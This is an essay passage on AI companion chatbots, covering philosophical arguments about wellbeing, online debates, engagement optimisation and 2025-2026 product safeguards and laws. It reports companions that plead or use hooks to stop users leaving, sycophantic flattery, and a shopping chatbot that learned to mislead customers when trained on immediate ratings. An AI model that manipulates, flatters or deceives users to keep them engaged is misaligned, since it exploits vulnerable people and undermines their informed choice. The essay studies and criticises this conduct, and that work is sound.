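Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want less because of what they can get. Jon Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account this happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to want less. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people living in poverty or under oppression, who may say they are satisfied because they have stopped hoping for more.

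The idea of adaptive preferences fits some companion users better than Martin. A man who says after years of rejection that he never wanted a girlfriend may have an adaptive preference before he opens the app. Martin lost interest in his friends when he could still see them, so his case doesn't start as sour grapes. It could become that if his friends stop calling after two years of excuses, because human company will then be harder to get and he will have a motive to think little of it.

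Elster also suggests testing whether a preference reverses once the option returns. If it does, the preference was probably an adaptation, and if it doesn't, it is more likely to come from experience. If Martin met someone he liked and his old interest came back, we should discount his claim that he doesn't need people.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, has pointed out that the idea of adaptive preferences could be used to dismiss the testimony of disabled people who say their lives are good. Everyone's preferences adapt to something, so calling Martin's preference adaptive is a reason to ask how he came by it, but it isn't enough to overrule him.

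### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experience they desired, such as seeming to make a friend or write a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something matters besides how life feels from the inside. *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* explains that he then added a transformation machine, which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and thought we would refuse that too. A companion like Martin's partly does what both machines do, but Martin did not choose the sort of person he became.

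Survey evidence for the experience machine argument is mixed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, although philosophers long treated the argument as a decisive refutation of hedonism. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84 percent of participants refused to plug in, but about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms, for example by worrying that the machine would break. When Weijers also asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, 55 percent chose the machine. In another study, replacing the machine with a pill raised the share choosing pleasure from 29 to 53 percent, though someone who takes a mood-lifting pill stays in the real world.

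Part of the explanation seems to be that people prefer what they already have. Many people who imagine they are already in the machine say they would stay. This bias weakens both sides of the argument about companions. Critics may recoil from Martin's life because it is strange to them, and Martin may want to keep it because he is used to it.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, defends Nozick by arguing that asking what we would choose only helps us consider the question that matters, which is whether plugging in would be best for someone. Most people still think it wouldn't be, and they tend to think that the rare person who would welcome the machine is making a mistake. If they are right, neither pleasure nor getting what one wants is enough for a good life, and Martin's endorsement can't settle his case.

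That conclusion relies on an intuition that hedonists have tried to explain away. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* argues that we want contact with reality because wanting it usually leads to happiness. On that view, our unease about Martin reflects a rule of thumb that usually works, and he might be an exception. Roger Crisp, writing on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, finds it hard to see why being in the real world should matter at all.

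The machine also differs from a companion in that Nozick's user forgets having plugged in, whereas Martin knows what he is talking to and still goes to work in the morning. In *Re-Examining Nozick’s Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*, Vlad proposes a fairer test in which people have shorter sessions, can extend them, and remember their ordinary lives. Many people who would refuse a lifetime in the machine might accept an hour in the evening and then add more.

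In Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman, a man dies happy, believing that his family and colleagues love him, but they were all pretending for their own gain. Most people judge his life worse than one that felt the same and contained real love. Many companion users are not deceived as he was. One member of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him."

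Under Fred Feldman's version of hedonism, such a user might still lack something, because pleasures count for more when they are taken in something true. Much of Martin's evening would keep its full value, including his enjoyment of a companion's joke that really is good. But his pleasure when the companion says it missed him all day would count for less, because nothing missed him, and that may be the part of the evening he cares about most.

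### Whether one-sided love is worth having

The usual objection to loving an AI is that it can't love back. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept this and make the less familiar argument that the user can't be a friend to the AI either. Being someone's friend means caring about how their life goes for their own sake, and a chatbot has no life to go well or badly. The comparison with pets fails because a dog has needs of its own.

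Their argument applies to current systems and would fail for an AI that had interests of its own. It also does not rule out that people might reasonably relate to chatbots as they do to works of art or fictional characters. It is therefore a stronger objection to describing Martin's companion as a friend than to his enjoying it.

Other philosophers think a one-sided bond can be enough. Lott and Hasselberger report that Nancy Jecker defends "e-friendship", a fond and committed regard for a robot that gives none in return. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn reject the requirement that a friend feel love or something like it. Danaher (2019) goes further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, arguing that robots could plausibly be friends even in Aristotle's demanding sense. In a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher writes that critics think such friendship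 needs mutuality, authenticity, equality and diversity. He adds that robots that fall short could still complement human friendships.

This fallback seems easier to defend than the main claim, but it doesn't help Martin, whose companion has replaced his friends. If mutual love is an objective good, Martin lacks nearly all of it, whereas a man who has a wife and two close friends as well as a chatbot lacks none. Martin's loss is that he no longer spends Fridays with his friends, and it would be much the same if he had spent them on model railways instead.

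### The argument on the forums

Much of the public argument took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, before most of the research on companions existed. Kaj Sotala's *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023) called romance with chatbots promising. Sotala disclosed that he worked for a company that made coaching chatbots, though he didn't expect anyone to fall in love with them.

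He took seriously the worry that users would end up happier than if they were alone but less happy than with a human partner. He replied that a chatbot can still be better than a bad relationship, and might give someone the confidence to leave one or to ask for better treatment. Very lonely people often don't date because they are convinced it is hopeless, and a chatbot that eased their loneliness might make rejection less frightening. He also cited a man whose chatbot girlfriend supported him so unconditionally that he wanted to do the same for his wife.

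Sotala compared emotional needs with hunger. A starving person thinks only of food, while someone who has eaten can wait. He answered the complaint that a bot's understanding is fake by asking, "is that a problem, if your needs get met anyway?" Keeping a journal also helps people, though nobody expects the paper to understand. He thought companions might resemble the characters whom novelists treat as imaginary friends while still marrying and raising children.

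The later trials give the hunger comparison little support. People who used Replika wanted company no less afterward than people who played word games. In the OpenAI trial, people who became keener to confide in AI became less keen to confide in humans, the opposite of what we would expect from Sotala's account. But most of those participants were not the desperately lonely people he had in mind.

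A commenter called Raemon objected that Sotala was judging the chatbots of 2023, and that within five to ten years chatbots would have faces and voices and be far more intelligent. Raemon argued that fewer people would then look for human partners, which would shrink the pool for everyone else, and that easy relationships would change what people expected of difficult ones. Sotala replied that companions could encourage their users to date and coach them in it. Raemon doubted that companies would build such companions, since Facebook doesn't tell people to take a break.

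They disagreed mainly about incentives. Sotala thought Facebook was the wrong comparison, because people stay there for their friends, whereas chatbot users can switch as easily as players change computer games. If a manipulative bot made its users miserable, Sotala expected them to notice and leave for a more wholesome one. This underestimates attachment. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that attachment to a chatbot can keep users from leaving as effectively as a network of friends does.

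In 2025 Sotala became more pessimistic after reading enthusiastic reviews of GPT-4o at its most sycophantic. He still thought Facebook was a poor comparison, because people had used it while disliking it. But he now worried that many people would sincerely believe a flattering chatbot was good for them, as members of a misguided movement believe in their cause. His earlier hope had depended on users recognising a bad companion and putting pressure on the market, but users like Martin, who endorse what has happened to them, apply no such pressure.

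Another LessWrong essay predicted that AI partners would make conversation with human partners seem worse by comparison, because software is endlessly patient and would know more about the user than any person could. Its author expected no demographic crisis. People would still have human partners but would feel, at the back of their minds, that the AI understood them better. If that happened, some of the harm would fall on husbands and wives who had never used the app.

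### Births, freedom and the misery of the alternative

Roman Leventov took the most alarmed position. He thought there was about a 75 percent chance that rapid, unregulated growth of AI partners would harm society about as much as social media has. His central scenario is a young man who struggles to find a girlfriend and tries an AI one. After a year he leaves the AI because he feels he is missing real life. Human dates seem flaky and dull by comparison, and after some years he goes back to the AI. He is at peace, though sad that he will have no children. Leventov argued that if this happened to many men across a generation, there would be fewer couples and fewer births.

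He proposed barring new users under 30, except on a psychotherapist's recommendation or if they had a condition that could endanger a human partner. He also wanted companies to run long experiments before selling to young people. He admitted that he was not a psychologist and invited experts to correct him.

The effect on births depends on how many people withdraw permanently and how many children they would otherwise have had. In a country where women have 1.6 children on average, companions that kept 3 percent of people from ever having a family would lower the average to about 1.55 if those people would otherwise have had as many children as everyone else. If half of them would have stayed childless anyway, the average would fall to about 1.58. A drop as large as the one Leventov describes would require far more people to withdraw permanently. The existing trials lasted weeks and did not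 measure births, so they can neither confirm nor rule out a drop of that size. Sotala also pointed out that some people already raise children with a friend rather than a romantic partner.

Many commenters were angry. Some objected that the state should not decide whom or what adults may talk to, or push them towards parenthood. Others asked what the young men were supposed to do instead. One said the proposal was to keep frustrated people frustrated because their suffering was useful to society, and added that nobody would take romantic novels from young women, or bar them from university, to raise the birth rate. Another complained that Leventov had not explained who benefits from more births, or why that would justify limiting anyone's freedom.

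An exemption on a therapist's advice also had a practical flaw. One commenter put the rate of depression among 12- to 17-year-olds at 20 percent, so the exemption could admit many of the most vulnerable. Leventov wanted defenders of AI romance to show that his scenario was unlikely, and his critics wanted him to show that it was likely before restricting anyone, but neither side could. That favours the critics in the case of adults, because a ban would definitely do some harm, while the harm it would prevent is speculative. It favours them less in the case of a 16-year-old boy, whom we already protect from many things he would choose.

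Neil McArthur, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba, argues in *More people are considering AI lovers, and we shouldn't judge* (2025) that we should accept romantic relationships with AI as potentially beneficial and healthy. He reasons that we generally respect people's intimate choices when they harm nobody else, and that human relationships carry serious risks of their own. He expects most users to keep human partners and friends alongside the AI, but he still wants better privacy rules and restrictions for young users.

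His principle covers Martin well if the choice was Martin's. A commenter who disliked Leventov's politics added the necessary qualification that a company with a research department devoted to making its product hard to leave does not respect anyone's free will. Freedom is an argument against both banning companions and tuning them to be hard to leave.

### Wrongs that don't depend on his happiness

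A company can wrong Martin by deceiving him even if he is doing well, and the deception needn't involve pretending to be human. Leventov predicted that a companion would tell a user who asked to meet "probably not yet" instead of explaining that it has no body. A user can also know that he is talking to software without knowing that the company chose the software's goodbyes because they kept people online. He might be happy with the arrangement if he knew, but the company has not let him decide.

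Exploitation can also leave its victim better off. A pharmacist who charges a desperate patient a hundred times the normal price for a medicine takes advantage of her even if the medicine saves her life. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) accuse companion apps of a similar kind of exploitation. They adapt Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, an attachment to something that promises happiness but obstructs it. They argue that companies sell relief from loneliness yet can profit from prolonging it, and they call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox".

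They describe three ways this happens. Constant affirmation makes users rely on the app to manage their feelings. The company keeps all the power, since it can change the companion's personality or prices at will and only the user can get hurt. Time with the companion also replaces the practice that human relationships require. They point to Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and people with childhood trauma. They also cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, which advertising could multiply by five.

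The article is theoretical and relies on other people's studies, and Muldoon and Parke grant that not every user is affected. The paradox also holds only if dependent users are more profitable than contented ones, which is uncertain for a company that earns its money from subscriptions. Their argument about the advertisements is stronger. Targeting people because they are emotionally wounded, then charging them for more intimacy as they grow attached, is exploitative whether or not they later say they are happy.

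The remaining kind of harm is harm to other people. Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, argue that selling men control over a feminised partner presents such control as normal and so subordinates real women. This is plausible for some apps, but many users are women with artificial boyfriends, and whether users carry the attitude into their other relationships is an empirical question. Gertz, in *AI, intimacy, and the end of love*, points to the data, hidden moderation work, water and energy that each chat requires, but any use of a chatbot requires these. A LessWrong commenter raised a danger more specific to romance, asking what someone's bot would think of the war in Ukraine and how hard it would be for the company to change the bot's opinion.

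Martin's friends miss him, but this alone doesn't make them victims. People also see less of their friends when they enter a monastery, marry or take a demanding job, and friends have no right to a person's time. A wife or child does have claims on him, and an ageing parent might too.

### If the companion were honest

Suppose Martin's companion says plainly that it is software and feels nothing. Nobody has tuned it for engagement, it doesn't try to keep him talking when he says goodbye, and its price is modest. The complaint about deception no longer applies, and neither does most of the complaint about exploitation. The company could still alter the companion overnight, but Martin could avoid that by running an open model on his own computer, as Sotala expected people to do.

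His tastes might change anyway. The warm models in the British trial raised people's interest in AI companionship even though nobody had tuned them for engagement, and a patient listener who is free every evening competes with tired friends under any business model. Raemon's shrinking pool of partners and Leventov's fewer births could therefore still happen, though presumably on a smaller scale. Lott and Hasselberger's argument also still applies, because candour doesn't give software a life of its own. Muldoon and Parke likewise list limits they think no current design can remove, such as having no body and no needs the user could meet.

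So Martin could lose something important without anyone having wronged him. That would be a reason for his friends to call him, and perhaps for him to reconsider, but a much weaker reason for a government to step in.

Martin's endorsement would also deserve more weight if the company had honestly warned him beforehand. It could tell new users, for example, that many people who talk to a companion every night for a year lose interest in dating. If Martin read that and went ahead, he would have accepted the change by the standards he held before it, and his earlier and later wishes would mostly stop conflicting. No company can honestly give that warning yet, because nobody has followed romantic users for long enough to know whether it is true.

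## Safeguards in product design and law

Shi and colleagues want ChatGPT, similar assistants and companion apps to start warning new users now that conversations may become emotional support and may leave them less inclined to turn to people. They also want the assistant to point out when a conversation has drifted from a task into emotional support. Companies can't yet honestly give the stronger warning that new users may lose interest in dating.

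A warning doesn't change the product itself. Other safeguards change what a company trains its companion to achieve, restrict what the companion can say, or limit who can use it and for how long. Only changing the training objective addresses engagement optimisation directly, and American lawmakers have done the least about training objectives.

### Rewarding time that users still value later

A company could reward a companion for time that users still consider well spent weeks later, rather than for keeping them talking. It could reuse most of Chai's method. It would choose users at random, ask them after a month whether their time with the companion had been worthwhile, and train a reward model to predict their answers from their conversations. That model could then score new replies immediately.

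The survey would have to include people who had stopped using the companion. Suppose 1,000 people try a clinging version and another 1,000 try a plain one. After a month, 600 still use the clinging version, and 420 of them (70 percent) call the time well spent. Of the 900 who still use the plain version, 585 (65 percent) say the same. A survey inside the app would reach only these remaining users, so it would favour the clinging version. But if a tenth of those who left each version also called the time well spent, the figures for everyone who started would be 46 percent for the clinging version and 59.5 percent for the plain one.

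Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *RLHS*, with a chatbot that advised customers on what to buy. Training on immediate ratings taught it to mislead them about the products. When raters saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before rating it, the trained chatbot was more honest and more useful. But simulating what a year of companionship does to someone is much harder than simulating whether a product has the feature a customer needs.

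Delayed judgements would also do little to help Martin, because he would say that his evenings were well spent. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with judging a whole year by a person's preferences at the end of it. A company could partly correct for this by asking new users how they hope to be living in a year, and later asking about their friends and sleep as well as the app.

Shi and colleagues propose that regulators make companies separate emotional support from engagement metrics. Companies could, for example, exclude emotional conversations from the data used for engagement training. This may help less than it seems to, because the model could still learn from other conversations that warmth brings people back, and be just as warm in emotional ones.

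### What the largest developers measure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The company also tested its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance. By its automated grading, a new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

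The improvement is large, but the test measures only replies, not what happens to users. A reply can score well for encouraging someone to keep up with friends even if the person never contacts them. OpenAI also chose the definition of attachment, and a stricter or looser one could change the 1.2 million figure considerably.

Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3 percent of interactions on general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of conversations with Claude. Neither figure measures how many people are attached, because one devoted user may have thousands of conversations, or a single one that lasts for weeks.

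### Goodbyes, claims of feeling and memory

The evidence is strongest for having companions say a plain goodbye. Hardly anyone in the farewell experiments kept chatting after one, and the app Flourish already operates without manipulation. Pleading and threats made people want to quit, which gives companies a commercial reason to drop them. Hooks such as "one more thing" didn't have that effect, so a rule would matter most for them.

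The British trial indirectly supports limits on AI companions' claims to have feelings. Its warmer models increased people's interest in AI companionship and their belief that AI systems have feelings. But those models also joked, flattered and showed a personal interest in users, so the trial can't show what would happen if a company removed only the claims of feeling. A company could also make its model too cold, since people who said goodbye to the coldest model were more likely to feel worse about the AI afterwards.

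Some reformers would also restrict memory. Shi and colleagues want a limit on what an assistant carries over from one emotional conversation to the next. In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a report on boys and young men, Gill proposes that companions remember things only if the user opts in. In the British trial, though, memory hardly affected attachment over a month, so restricting it might do more to protect users' privacy than to reduce attachment.

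A company can shut down a companion without warning, even one that says goodbye politely. Users who imagined their companion turning cold expected to mourn less if they could return to the old version. This is the closest thing to a test of a safeguard against sudden changes, and it suggests that companies should keep old versions available for a while. Soulmate's users had a week's notice and GPT-4o's had two weeks, but nobody randomly assigned which users got notice, so its effect on their grief is unknown.

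### Breaks, reminders and age limits

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. The trial that took AI away from regular ChatGPT users for two weeks offers some support for breaks, because their loneliness fell slightly. But the researchers paid participants and blocked the services, which is a much stronger measure than a reminder users can dismiss with one tap.

Many reminders would also come too late. California and New York both set the interval at three hours of continuing conversation. Figures cited by Claypool put average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, so a typical user would never see a reminder. Participants in the British trial became more interested in AI companionship after talking for only five to ten minutes a day. Gill suggests quiet hours on school nights and limits on late-night use, which would at least reach teenagers who lose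 sleep talking to a companion.

Most people in love with an AI companion know that it is an AI, as did the software engineer who fell for Charlotte, so a reminder gives them no new information. It could, however, make them feel less heard. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can help people feel heard but that labelling a reply as AI reduces the effect. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in 2026 that compulsory reminders may not help people who knowingly seek out a chatbot and could distress those who are already isolated. Their argument is not a trial result, but it counts against Gill's suggestion of giving reminders at "heightened moments", because a frightened person who has just confided in a companion may not benefit from being reminded that it is an AI.

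Age limits are a blunter safeguard. Character.AI announced in late 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Gill objects that a ban can deprive a vulnerable teenager of the only listener they regularly turn to. He also points out that vulnerability rises again in early adulthood, when people leave home, and that some younger teenagers have plenty of support.

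### What the law covers

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Does it reach engagement optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Self-harm protocol; AI notices; break reminders for known minors | No |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Self-harm protocol; AI notices for all users | No |
| New York's 2026 law | In force from 1 January 2027 | Bans 12 kinds of feature for minors | Only if it overrides safety guardrails |
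| Federal GUARD Act | Bill | Bans companions for minors; age checks; AI notices | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Breaks, easy exit and notice of withdrawal, in the 2025 draft | Yes, if dependence is a design goal |
| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation in force | Bans seriously harmful manipulation; AI notices | Possibly, in severe cases |

California passed SB 243 in October 2025. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship. Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

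The enacted law omits a ban that appeared in an earlier version. BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a machine-written summary, describes the ban as covering unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement. *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, said the version that passed the state Senate would prohibit chatbots from manipulating engagement.

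In September 2026 California added a law requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Auditors could in principle examine training objectives, but only for their effects on children.

New York's 2025 law gives adults slightly more protection. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires companies to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. But *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could argue that this exempts a general assistant, even one that a user has fallen in love with.

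New York's new law for minors, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), closes most of that gap by covering almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A tool for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. With minors, chatbots may not claim human emotions or a personal relationship, use flattery or emotional appeals, or encourage them to keep secrets. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

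It is also the only American law discussed here that mentions engagement optimisation. It prohibits outputs that "optimize user engagement" only when they "supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". A company could therefore comply while tuning a chatbot to bring teenagers back every day, as long as the tuning doesn't override a guardrail. The ban on emotional appeals should cover pleading when a user says goodbye, but it may not cover the hook, which appeals to curiosity.

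One clause could do harm because it stops a chatbot from using anything a minor said about their health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, the clause would require the chatbot to ignore that a 15-year-old had told it the night before that she wanted to die. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who complains that several categories are broad or undefined and asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

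**The federal GUARD Act** would ban AI companions for minors. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by late June. The version in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would require every chatbot to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is an AI. The committee dropped an earlier requirement to repeat this every 30 minutes. The bill would also freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect, until the user proved they were an adult. Adults could therefore lose contact with a partner overnight, whereas Replika's users could still talk to their changed companions in 2023.

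Alternative bills in Congress also focus on children. The CHATBOT Act would require family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The SAFE KIDS Act is partly a response to worries about what its sponsor called "unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

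In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The companies include OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's maker. The inquiry is a study and does not limit how the companies train their chatbots.

American adults otherwise depend mostly on general law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer-protection laws, partly for deceiving adults. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists claims that individuals can bring, for example that a company designed an unreasonably dangerous product or failed to warn of its dangers. A court hearing such a claim could examine engagement training that no companion law mentions.

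China has gone furthest. Its internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that forbade companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The draft also required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave without obstruction, and give notice before withdrawing a feature. These duties covered adults too. A company could still argue that it had aimed only at retention and that dependence was a side effect. Companies can also comply by closing the service. Doubao and Qwen closed their companion features when the final rules took effect in July 2026, and Cheng Yu lost Airui as a result.

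The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions. Its AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults and applies even when this effect is unintended, so it could cover a companion that learned to deceive its users through engagement training. But a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and loneliness doesn't clearly fall under any of these. Data protection law has had a more concrete effect. Italy's regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the app lacked effective age checks.

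### Free speech, privacy and ways around the rules

The think tank ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the act tramples free speech and excludes parents from the decision. Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. Tech Oversight's *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* celebrates a judge's refusal to accept the free-speech defence in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. But the judge ruled at an early stage, and the parties settled before any appeal court could consider the question.

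New York's law is more vulnerable to this objection than an audit requirement would be, because it lists things a chatbot may not say, including personal opinions. A limit on the measurements a company may use in training seems easier to defend, though a company could still argue that training is how it decides what its chatbot will say.

States also face federal opposition to their AI laws. An executive order created a federal task force to challenge them in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

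Age checks burden adults as well. New York's law forbids the listed features unless the operator has verified that the user is an adult, so any adult there who wants a companion that professes love will have to prove their age. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID and that identity checks endanger privacy and anonymity. The danger is greater with a romantic companion, because a leak could connect someone's name with their intimate conversations. New York's law reduces this danger by requiring operators to offer at least one method that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to them, and to delete the data after the check. This is a better compromise than the GUARD Act's, though adults must still trust whoever does the checking.

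Rules written for companion apps can also miss the general assistants on which most companionship happens. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are seeking exemptions for some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a set of similar state bills. Most of them exempt web applications, which could let Google and Meta avoid the rules. New York's new law covers general assistants by defining them by what they do, but so far only for minors.

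Strict rules may also send users to obscure apps or to models on their own computers. Claypool cites a count of at least 337 companion products earning money in 2025, more than a third of them released that year, so regulators would struggle to monitor them all. Rae has already moved Barry from ChatGPT to another platform, and Rob built his own. If an adult like Martin ran a model at home, a company would no longer adjust his partner to keep him talking, but a suicidal teenager who did the same would lose the crisis referral that California and New York now require.
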